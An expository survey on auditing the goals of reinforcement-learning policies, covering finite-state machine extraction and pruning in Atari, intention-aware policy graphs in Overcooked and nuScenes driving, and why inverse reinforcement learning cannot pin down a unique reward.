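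### Why the smallest machine can mislead

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimal machines were a poor starting point for closer analysis. Minimization merges any states it can without changing the logged actions, even if a person would see the situations as unrelated. In one Ms. Pac-Man machine, a single state covered a frame from early in the game, one from near the end, one with no ghost nearby and one with a ghost very close. To see whether the agent flees from ghosts, a reader would need separate states for situations with and without a ghost nearby.

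Minimization can also change how much a machine appears to depend on the screen. Before minimization, the two Boxing machines had no decision points, meaning that the next state never depended on the observation. Afterwards they had 19 and 14 states, all of them decision points. Minimization also took one of the Pong machines from no decision points to three.

Blank cells are the likely reason. That Pong machine had 383 states and 369 observation codes, giving a table of about 141,000 cells. The game ran much the same way each time, so most states probably occurred with only a few observations and nearly all the cells stayed blank. This put few constraints on what minimization could merge. The log then fits both a script that ignores the screen and a rule that ignores memory. A memoryless machine that wins shows that this version of Pong can be won without memory, but the network may still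 use its memory.

Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and apply what they call interpretable reductions, which simplify the drawing without changing the policy. A chain of states with no branches becomes one arrow labelled with its length. Multiple arrows from one state to another also become one. If the policy goes round a loop a fixed number of times, the program unrolls the loop into a chain. Finally, a person marks the stretches at the start and end of the game where actions have no effect, and each becomes a single arrow.

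Only the decision points remain, and there are often very few. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points. However, unrolling loops assumes that the policy doesn't leave a loop in response to something on the screen. It might be responding to something that always happened on schedule in the logged runs, and the simplified drawing would hide that dependence.

### Testing whether a branch matters

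The Pong policy wins every point with much the same shot. Its reduced machine has a single decision point, which it enters once per round and leaves by one of three branches. To find out what the choice depends on, Danesh and colleagues developed differential attention. They take an image o₁ that led to one branch and an image o₂ that led to another, and find the units of the observation code that differ between them. For each such unit f, measured before rounding, the method gives every pixel i a share Sᵢ of the difference, so that

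Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂).

Averaging the sizes of these shares over the differing units gives a map of the pixels that matter most for the choice. The method adapts integrated gradients, a technique that compares an image with a blank or random one.

In Pong, the machine was branching on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which on its own would suggest a player choosing its shot by watching the ball, but the two images were almost identical.

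Functional pruning tests whether such a choice affects the score. At each decision point, the program removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the machine down the most used branch whenever it would have taken the removed one. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the program leaves the branch out. The pruned machine may act differently from the original, because the test is only of whether the choice mattered. Danesh and colleagues compare an unnecessary branch to a driver's choice between two equally good routes based on whether the temperature is odd or even.

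The table shows results for one pair of code sizes per task. The counts include the start and end of each game, which probably explains Pong's second decision point.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score | Score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
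| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

All seven Atari policies kept their scores after losing every decision point. The same happened with a second pair of code sizes, even though one Space Invaders machine started with 102 decision points. It also happened with policies trained by R2D2, a newer algorithm whose Space Invaders policy scored about 51,000.

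These results undermine a common way of reading attention maps. In Ms. Pac-Man, pruning removed all 34 decision points and the score rose slightly, so the agent did not need to choose between branches based on the ghosts. Yet at one of those decision points, the attention map highlighted the positions of the player's character and, more weakly, a ghost, which would naturally suggest that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

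Pruning keeps or removes a branch based only on the designer's score, which is a problem when looking for a wrong goal. If an agent takes the red-floored path whenever two paths are equally long, pruning would remove that branch and the evidence of a preference for red. An auditor should keep a list of the removed branches and check what each one depended on.

### Tasks that involve chance

Observations matter in the three control tasks, which vary from one episode to the next. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The pruned machine mostly alternates between two states, pushing left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then right until a combination of velocity and angle switches it back.

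In Acrobot, two linked rods hang down, and the agent turns the joint between them to swing the lower end up to a given height. The machine turns the joint one way while the rods rise, reverses when the second rod can go no further, and repeats this until the rods have enough momentum. Danesh and colleagues could not clearly explain this strategy from the minimal machine.

Both machines correct themselves in response to what happens, but so does the thermostat, which Bennett denied had a goal.

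The machines extracted for Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft with three engines, were much larger. Pruning only reduced the number of decision points from 195 to 184 with one pair of code sizes and from 249 to 230 with the other. Distance to the ground was usually the most important feature. At the first decision point, the most important feature was the craft's velocity, and the policy fired the engine that would steady the craft. Danesh and colleagues found it hard to describe the machine concisely. Among these policies, therefore, the one that relies most on observations has the least readable machine.

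Lunar Lander also supports the blank-cell explanation. Minimizing a machine did not change the score in any of the deterministic games, but the scores of the two Lunar Lander machines fell after minimization, from 180.4 to 165 and from 204.9 to 147. When episodes vary, the machine probably reaches combinations of state and observation that are missing from the log, and the entries filled in for them during minimization turn out to be wrong.

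Danesh and colleagues had difficulty applying the method to Atari games with added randomness. The sequences of codes from different episodes overlapped only partly, and most states appeared in only one episode. They offer two possible explanations. The rounding and reductions may be inadequate, so that the machine separates situations that the network treats alike. Alternatively, the network may store many patterns, each close to a script, and follow whichever is nearest to its current input. If the second explanation is right, there may be no compact strategy to extract, let alone a goal. Swapping codes between similar moments in different episodes would help distinguish the two explanations, because the swap should have little effect on the network's actions if the rounding had separated those moments needlessly.

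Small machines can also handle non-deterministic tasks, as the three-node controllers from Hudák and colleagues show. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much memory a policy needs to reproduce an expert's behaviour. In one task, a simulated robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, then has to wait before acting. Each cue has two possible values, so the robot needs two bits of memory until it grasps the object, one bit until it places it, and none afterwards. In 32 training runs with policies whose only memory was a discrete code, the code carried 2.03–2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 after it.

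We can learn something about what a policy is preparing to do from this kind of measurement, because the robot's actions while it waits are the same for every combination of cues. The measurement is complete only if the code carries all the information that passes from earlier observations to later actions. When Li and colleagues read a discrete code from a network that also kept its continuous memory, they measured only 1.06 bits at a point where the task required two, and the rest was in the continuous memory, which they had not measured. A policy can also store information in the robot's pose. Koul and colleagues' inserted codes avoid the problem of unmeasured internal memory, since the modified network has no other internal memory, but an outside observer's small machine may not.

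### Do deterministic games invite scripts?

One can object that the Atari results reveal little about neural policies, because a deterministic game can always be played with a fixed sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that remembers sequences of actions and repeats the best one it has found. The paper also introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action. With sticky actions, the Brute's score in Space Invaders fell from 1,432 to 148. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural agent, scored 673 when trained in the deterministic game and 687 when trained with sticky actions.

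Danesh and colleagues reply that a network won't necessarily learn a script just because one exists, and that most of their policies did branch on observations before pruning. This is correct, but it also limits what pruning can show. If a policy tracks the ball, and the ball always arrives in the same way, the policy's moves form a script that would work just as well without screen input. Pruning would find that script, even though the policy could respond to a ball that arrived differently.

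Experiments outside games support this caution. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) reports a physical experiment on controlling drag in a flow, in which measurements of the flow made a good policy much easier to learn. Yet replaying the recorded actions without any measurements gave similar average results under matched conditions. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023), simple oscillators that ignore the sensors performed respectably in five locomotion environments. A script's success therefore depends partly on the task.

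However, training with randomness does not make policies use the features their designers have in mind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained with sticky actions and tested them on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. A DQN agent's typical score fell from 19 to −15, and the score of an agent trained with PPO, another common algorithm, fell from 18 to −15. An IMPALA agent's score fell only from 9 to 6. When all the cars in Freeway stood still, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0. In a study with human players, scores rose sharply on 11 of 15 altered games.

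Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, found a related fault in games with random starting positions and random events. They measured how strongly each past image affected an agent's estimate of future reward. Earlier images affected the estimate even when the current image showed everything relevant, in every memory design and task they tested. Neural policies evidently pick up irrelevant dependencies in random games too, much as the Pong policy did with odd and even rounds.

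### When the game changes

An extracted model helped explain the collapse in Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) took agents that receive the positions of the objects on the screen and converted their policies into decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. This strategy works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 99%.

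The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the tree-based agents and ordinary neural agents that learned from images fell to the level of random play. This confirmed what the tree had suggested, that the agents relied on seeing the opponent. Importance maps for the neural agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so those agents had appeared to use everything a good player would.

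*HackAtari* (2024) classes this behaviour as goal misgeneralization. A low score alone does not establish that, because an agent would lose whether it was skilfully following the opponent's paddle or acting incoherently. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the agent's movements with the paddle's.

No one could have drawn this hypothesis from a pruned script, because the script contains no observations. It would make the same moves whether the opponent was visible, invisible or motionless. The full machine has observation codes, but its entries for an unfamiliar screen are blank. Even a machine that reproduces a perfect score of 21 may not show whether the policy would follow the ball, the opponent's paddle or neither in an altered game. To find out, an auditor has to run the network in that game.

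## Can a suspected goal be tested on a graph of the policy's behaviour?

An auditor who suspects that a policy has a particular goal, such as keeping level with the opponent's paddle in Pong, can test the idea with an intention-aware policy graph, a method designed by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues. The auditor proposes a goal and uses the graph to estimate how likely the agent is to achieve it from each state. The method needs only a log of the agent's actions and the states that followed, so it works even when the weights and the reward function are secret.

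### From a suspicion to a probability

The analyst chooses predicates, which are simple descriptions of a situation such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty". Each combination of predicates is one abstract state. A program estimates P(s) and P(a, s′ | s) by counting how often each state s occurs in the log and how often each action a and next state s′ follow it. The result is a policy graph like Topin and Veloso's, except that a person chooses how to group the states.

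The analyst then writes down the suspected goal as a "desire" d, which consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire in those states. For "deliver soup", S_d contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and a_d is "interact". "Desire" refers only to the analyst's hypothesis, and the analyst doesn't need to assume anything about the network's internals.

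A quick check is to see how often the agent takes the action a_d when it is in S_d. If it never does, the hypothesis fails. But most agents spend little time in such states, so this check ignores most of their behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore calculate an intention value I_d(s) for every state, which is the probability that the agent will eventually fulfil d if it starts from s:

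I_d(s) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s) I_d(s′) if s is outside S_d, and

I_d(s) = P(a_d | s) + Σ_{s′} P(s′, a ≠ a_d | s) I_d(s′) if s is in S_d.

The program first gives each state in S_d the value P(a_d | s). It then works backwards, passing a share of each state's value to the states that lead to it, then to the states before those. It drops any contribution below a cut-off, usually 0.0001.

People tend to read too much into small probabilities, so the analyst also sets a commitment threshold C and credits the agent with the intention only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. The credited share is the proportion of time the agent spends in those states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use it to measure interpretability, because it shows how often the analyst can offer a reason for what the agent is doing. The fulfilment score, which they use to measure reliability, is the average of I_d over the credited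 states, weighted by the time spent in each. To score several desires together, the analyst takes the highest I_d in each state.

### Will the robot deliver its parcel?

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains three states: Corridor, where the robot is carrying a parcel towards the hatch; Hatch, where it has arrived with the parcel; and Charger, where it has parked for the rest of the run. From Corridor, it moves to Hatch on 60% of steps, stays in Corridor on 20%, and moves to Charger with the parcel still on board on 20%. From Hatch, it releases the parcel and then moves to Charger 90% of the time, and returns to Corridor the other 10%. The suspected desire is to release the parcel at the hatch.

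The program starts by giving Hatch a value of 0.9. It passes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 back to Corridor. Some of that value returns to Corridor (0.2 × 0.54 ≈ 0.11) because the robot can stay there, and some goes to Hatch (0.1 × 0.54 ≈ 0.05) because the robot can return to the corridor from the hatch. These contributions shrink until the values satisfy

I(Hatch) = 0.9 + 0.1 I(Corridor), and

I(Corridor) = 0.6 I(Hatch) + 0.2 I(Corridor).

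| State | Share of time | Probability of delivering the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 25% | 0.73 |
| Hatch | 15% | 0.97 |
| Charger | 60% | 0 |

With C = 0.5, the analyst credits the robot with the intention in Corridor and Hatch, so the credited share is 40% and the fulfilment score is (0.25 × 0.73 + 0.15 × 0.97)/0.40 ≈ 82%. Raising C to 0.8 leaves only Hatch, so the credited share falls to 15% and the fulfilment score rises to 97%. A more sceptical analyst, who sets a higher C, gets more reliable explanations for less of the robot's behaviour.

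The fulfilment score can never be lower than C, because it is an average of values that are all at least C. A score of 60% is therefore poor when C = 0.5. The score is also a prediction from the graph, not a count of delivered parcels, and is based on the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current abstract state. An auditor should therefore also count how often the agent fulfils the desire in runs that were not used to build the graph.

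### Results from Overcooked

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on the cooking game Overcooked, building each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. They used five kitchen layouts and the four sets of predicates from their entropy comparison. One pair of agents learned together by reinforcement learning. In another pair, one agent imitated human players and the other learned to work with it. As a baseline, they replaced one member of the first pair with an agent that acted at random. The suspected desires were to put the first onion in an empty pot, to add onions to a pot that already had some, and to deliver soup.

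The main results use C = 0.5. In a divided kitchen, one cook has the pots and the serving counter, and the other has the onions and dishes. There, in the first pair, the agent beside the pots had a credited share of 77% and a fulfilment score of 91%. In a small shared kitchen, the agents that delivered the soup had a credited share of only about 15%, because they seemed idle most of the time, but their fulfilment scores were still very high. Judging by the scores for separate desires, one agent in each pair mostly cooked while the other mostly delivered. The researchers at HPAI-BSC in Barcelona suggest that the agents divided the work because they would otherwise get in each other's way.

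The method also revealed a failure that the game score did not show. In a third kitchen, the agent trained with the human imitator never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the desires. The pair still averaged 102 points because the imitator did all the work.

Some results depend heavily on the threshold, C. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly common state in which an agent holds a dish in front of a finished pot of soup. The agent's probability of going on to deliver soup was 0.505. If C is 0.5, the analyst says the agent intends to deliver the soup, but if C is 0.51, the analyst has no explanation. The researchers traced the low probability to the agent's partner, which was close to the dishes and often took one to serve the soup itself.

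Good intention scores also do not guarantee a faithful graph. For one agent in the divided kitchen, all four sets of predicates gave similar intention scores, although the surrogates built from two of them had scored no points. A graph can therefore predict that an agent will fulfil a desire even when a surrogate that follows the graph would deliver nothing. One likely reason is that each abstract state combines several real situations, so the graph contains routes that no agent could follow from start to finish.

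### Why a random agent can look purposeful

The random agent also had a high fulfilment score in the shared kitchen, but it spent less than 0.1% of its time in credited states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think it sometimes fulfilled a desire because the game has few states. Suppose the random agent is holding soup in front of the serving counter. One of its six actions delivers the soup. Three turn the agent away from the counter, and also move it if the next tile is free. The other two, staying still and pushing against the counter, change nothing. The agent will therefore deliver the soup before it turns away with probability (1/6)/(1/6 + 3/6) = 0.25. It may also turn back and deliver the soup later, which raises I_d above 0.25. In a few states, I_d for one of the desires evidently reached 0.5. If any state qualifies at C = 0.5, the fulfilment score is at least 50%, even if the agent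 acts at random.

A high fulfilment score therefore does not establish a goal. The credited share separates the agents much better, since even 15% is at least 150 times the random agent's share. However, the cut-off probably accounts for part of this gap. The definition of I_d sets no time limit, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also treats an intention as reaching a goal over an unbounded horizon. If episodes never ended and every state remained reachable, a random agent would eventually fulfil every achievable desire, and I_d would be 1 everywhere. The cut-off prevents this by removing improbable routes. A particular sequence of six random choices among six actions has a probability of about 0.00002, so the cut-off removes it if each choice leads to a different state. A purposeful agent that reached its goal by many long and varied routes would also lose credit.

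Another problem is that a high intention value may be due mostly to the environment. If a conveyor belt carried the robot to the hatch, the robot could have a high intention value for reaching it without steering towards it. Montese (2026) acknowledges in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that the intention value mixes how much an agent favours an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, separate the two by comparing a policy with the best and worst possible policies for reaching an outcome. If P_π is the policy's probability of reaching it, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest that any policy could achieve, then

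intention quotient = (P_π − P_min)/(P_max − P_min), and

scope of agency = P_max − P_min.

In the example above, the robot reaches the hatch from the corridor with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If one policy could make its arrival certain and another could make it impossible, the quotient is 0.75 and the scope is 1. If a belt gives every policy the same probability of 0.75, the scope is 0, and the robot's arrival is no evidence of intention.

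Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied this to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. In the original scenario the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. They then varied the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and the truck's presence. Over 21 scenarios the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which met their thresholds for evidence of intentional behaviour. They also tested two other driving policies. One had a quotient of 0.14, which counts as evidence against intention. The other had a quotient of 0.53 and remained inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

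This is a much better baseline than random action, although a car that drove fast and ignored pedestrians might also score highly without aiming at anyone. The researchers accept that their evidence is incomplete because they do not know what the agent believes. Their method also requires an accurate model of the environment, which a log does not provide. Montese is developing a similar correction for policy graphs, called potential intention. It is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. If the graph is built only from a log, this maximum cannot include actions the agent never tried.

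### Goals that nobody listed

The method's main limit is that it tests only desires that the analyst has thought of and can express in the chosen predicates. In the divided kitchen, the cook with the onions and dishes cannot reach the pots or the serving counter, so the method attributed no intentions to it. Yet its partner could not have made or served any soup without the onions and dishes that this cook handed over. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires such as "put an onion on the counter".

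The analyst can easily add a desire that the predicates can express, but cannot write down "reach red floor" if no predicate records floor colour. The researchers therefore advise keeping the original observations so that the analyst can rebuild the graph with different predicates.

They also suggest searching the log for stretches of behaviour that the listed desires do not explain. In some stretches, no intention value reaches the threshold. In others, an intention value stays high for a long time without the agent fulfilling the intention, or the value falls again. A person then examines these stretches and proposes new desires or better predicates, or suggests that the agent has a fault.

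The researchers tried this on one run of the agent that had trained with the human imitator, in the divided kitchen. Between steps 40 and 70, the agent had high intention values for filling both pots and eventually chose one, apparently at random. Between steps 200 and 280, it had no credited intention. Both pots held finished soup, and the agent was waiting for a dish while its partner kept passing onions. The agent still had a purpose but no opportunity to pursue it. This was common, as the agent spent 80% of its time in this kitchen waiting for its partner.

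From about step 300, the agent stood beside the serving counter holding soup but did not deliver it. It kept trying to interact with an onion on the counter in front of it and turning away. This situation had never occurred in the data for the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear, because its partner could not pass dishes when onions filled the space. They report no test of this, but an auditor could place onions on different parts of the counter while the agent holds soup and check whether it goes to them before delivering.

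The search is a good partial answer to the problem of unlisted goals, since it led the researchers to a suspicion they had not started with. But it looks for unexplained behaviour, so it cannot show that an explanation is wrong if that explanation fits the data. For the run-right agent in its training levels, the wrong goal, "reach the coin", would have a high intention value at every step, so the search would find nothing to examine.

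The search can also make an analyst overconfident. Adding a desire can raise the combined credited share but never lower it. With enough desires and a low threshold, an analyst could explain almost everything that any agent does. An analyst who adds a desire to explain a puzzling stretch of behaviour should therefore test it on new episodes, preferably ones where it predicts different behaviour from other candidate desires.

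### Drivers on real roads

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 recorded driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset. The paper treats the vehicle as autonomous, but HPAI-BSC describes the subjects as human drivers, so the study tests the method on real human driving rather than on a trained policy.

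The researchers described each moment with eleven predicates, including speed, steering, position in the lane, and whether a pedestrian, crosswalk or stop sign was nearby. These allow about 123,000 combinations, but the scenes contain about 33,000 moments, so most combinations never appear in the log. The researchers listed safe desires, such as keeping to the lane or braking for pedestrians, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. The table shows the results with C = 0.5.

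| Desire | Credited share | Fulfilment score |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |

Montese and colleagues conclude that much of the driving is interpretable. But most of the credited share comes from lane keeping, so the high combined score mainly shows that drivers in a lane tend to stay in it. Lane keeping is very easy to fulfil, because a driver only has to go straight, accelerate or brake while moving forward in the correct lane with no turn coming up.

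The results for unsafe desires are also less alarming than they look. The first three rows imply that drivers also had a credited safe intention for 5.9 of the 6.2 percentage points in which they had an unsafe one (75.4 + 6.2 − 75.7 = 5.9). Such overlaps arise easily because a driver who approaches a stop sign at a steady speed for half a second and then brakes fulfils "ignore a stop sign" and then "approach a stop sign". To find drivers who ran a stop sign, the analyst would need a desire that covers the whole approach.

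At night, the credited share was zero for both approaching and ignoring stop signs. Montese and colleagues suggest that the vehicle may have had trouble seeing, that the labels may be wrong, or that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs. The definitions make the first explanation unlikely. A moving car near a stop sign either brakes or doesn't, so at least one of the two intention values must reach 0.5. Two zeros therefore imply that almost no moments in the night data are labelled as near a stop sign, so they aren't evidence about how people drive at night.

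The selection of scenes also affects the percentages. For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) selected 1,000 "interesting" 20-second scenes from drives in Boston and Singapore, favouring busy junctions, unusual road users and potentially dangerous situations. The credited shares would probably be different for ordinary driving.

Examining single scenes was more informative. In one, the intention to change lanes appeared later in the graph's values than in the recording. The researchers traced the discrepancy to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map. Later in the scene, another vehicle cut in and the driver braked almost to a stop. The method explains an action by how much it is expected to raise an intention value, and braking raised the value for a left lane change by only 0.008. The only intention above the threshold was to move right, at 0.589, but the driver did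 not do so at that moment. Montese and colleagues suggest that the driver was probably avoiding a collision, which was not on their list of desires.

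## What stays undetermined about the goal when the machine is exact?

An intention-aware policy graph can mislead because its log is too short or its predicates are too coarse. Fixing both would still leave some doubt about the goal. Even if we know exactly what a policy does in its training environment, many different rewards can make that policy the best one.

### A corridor with three possible goals

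In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. At each step it presses left or right, and pressing towards an end wall leaves it where it is. During training the coin always lies in cell 5, and the agent learns to press right everywhere. Its exact Moore machine, like the run-right agent's graph, has a single state, "right".

At least three rewards make this policy optimal. The agent could be rewarded for each step spent on the coin, each step spent in cell 5, or each press of "right". If we put the coin in cell 2 and start the agent in cell 3, the coin reward makes left optimal and the other two make right optimal. If the agent goes right, it may be heading for cell 5 or just pressing right. To tell these apart, we need another change, such as adding cells 6 and 7 and starting the agent in cell 7. An agent that wants cell 5 should then go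 left, while one rewarded for pressing right should stay against the wall. But an agent that wants the right-hand end of the corridor, wherever that is, should also stay there.

The one-state machine predicts "right" in all these tests, but it is exact only for the training corridor. The network may well respond to the coin's position, which never varied in that corridor.

### Rewards that fit the same policy

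Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work back from a policy to its reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state, so that a vector R lists the reward of each state. Call the action that the policy takes a₁, and let Pₐ be the table of transition probabilities for action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

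(P_{a₁} − Pₐ)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality holds for every state. The product (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R is the list of values V^π, the expected return from each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead to at least as much value, on average, as any alternative. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, shows, the immediate reward drops out of the comparison because it is the same for every action.

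In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step in cell 5, the values of cells 1 to 5 are 6.56, 7.29, 8.10, 9 and 10. Moving right always leads to a higher value than moving left, so the reward meets the condition.

A much stranger reward also meets it. This reward keeps the 1 in cell 5 and adds 1.7 for each step in cell 2. The agent can't stand still in cell 2, so it does better to pass through and stay in cell 5 for good. Cell 2 now has the highest reward in the corridor, but we can't tell this from the policy.

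Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, also meets the condition. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the one the researcher observed. A common remedy, which Martin describes in a university lecture, is to prefer rewards under which the policy's action beats the second-best action by a wide margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researcher, not the policy.

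Another family of equivalent rewards comes from potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. The discounted total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and the agent's choices can't affect that. Both rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order.

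Shaping can change how a reward looks. If Φ is the list of values above, the reward for being in cell 5 becomes a reward of 0 for every press of "right" and a penalty between 0.66 and 1.71 for every press of "left". A reader would naturally say that an agent with the first reward wants to reach cell 5 and that an agent with the second dislikes moving left.

### Which ambiguities matter in a new environment

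Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave different kinds of data unchanged. They treat an ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. If the use is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, all the rewards that an optimal policy leaves open are harmless, provided the policy takes every optimal action some of the time. (That condition rules out a constant reward in the corridor, because every action would then be optimal and the agent would sometimes press left.)

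An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than a perfect one. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A is the action's advantage, meaning its value minus the value of the best action, and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. Worse mistakes are rarer, so the frequencies reveal how much each choice matters. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if β is known, such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and a change they call S′-redistribution.

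S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose the corridor floor is wet, so pressing right moves the agent 80% of the time and leaves it in place 20% of the time. A reward of 1 for each successful move and a reward of 4 for each slip both average 0.8 per press, so we cannot tell them apart by watching the agent on this floor, however long we watch. If the floor dries and the agent stops slipping, the first reward gives 1 per press and the second gives nothing.

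In the extreme case, where an outcome never happened in training, its reward can be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever a new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old one's, any choice of average reward for each action is consistent with some reward function that fits the old behaviour. The result applies to reward functions that depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it cannot be redistributed among outcomes, so this particular ambiguity disappears.

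| What behaviour leaves open | Example | Effect in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the reward | 1 or 100 for the coin | None for an optimal agent |
| Potential shaping | Reward in cell 5, or matching penalties for moving left | None, if the whole formula carries over |
| Split between an action's outcomes | Reward for moving or for slipping | Can change the best action when the odds change |
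| Situations that never arose | Coin in cell 2 | Can change the best action as soon as they arise |

The coin belongs in the last row because a full description of the state includes the coin's position. Training never reached any state with the coin in cell 2.

An auditor needs the formula for the shaped reward, because a verbal summary of it can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose a new door takes the agent from cell 1 straight to cell 5 when it presses left. The shaped reward for that move is 0.9 × 10 − 6.56 = 2.44, so an agent in cell 2 should go left and use the door, as it should under the original reward. An auditor who had summarized the shaped reward as "dislikes moving left" would predict the opposite.

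One remedy is to watch the agent in several environments, as Brown and Young did when they measured preferences across many mazes. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that balance reward against randomness in their actions. They show that demonstrations for the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. An auditor usually can't change a finished policy's discount factor, but can change the environment. However, the theory assumes the agent acts well for its reward in every environment, and a trained network may be incompetent outside the one it learned in.

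### When the agent may plan badly

If the agent goes right when the coin is in cell 2, it may not want the coin, or it may want the coin but never have learned to notice where it is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to decide between such explanations.

An agent can be described as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and p is its planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Without assumptions about the planner, an observer therefore can't infer anything about the reward from the policy.

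"Always press right" has at least these explanations:

- The agent wants cell 5 and plans well.
- It wants nothing, and its planner returns "press right" whatever the reward.
- It gets a reward for each press of "right" and greedily takes the largest immediate reward.
- It hates cell 5 and always does what is worst by its own lights.

Preferring simple explanations would not reliably rule out the ones most people would reject as contrived, which are all but the first and perhaps the third. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy. The second and third explanations consist of the policy plus a few fixed instructions, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The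 fourth is the first with two minus signs added, so it is almost as simple as the first.

Goals may still help compress behaviour. The shortest program for a strong Go player may well contain a search procedure and a definition of winning. But we can call the whole program the "planner" and set the reward to zero without making the program noticeably longer. Simplicity can therefore favour a program that contains a goal, but we can't use it to identify which part of the program is the goal.

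Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation of a human's behavior is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is weaker for a small trained policy with few systematic errors, where the sensible explanation may be nearly as short as the contrived ones. Even then, simplicity can't be used to choose between them. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

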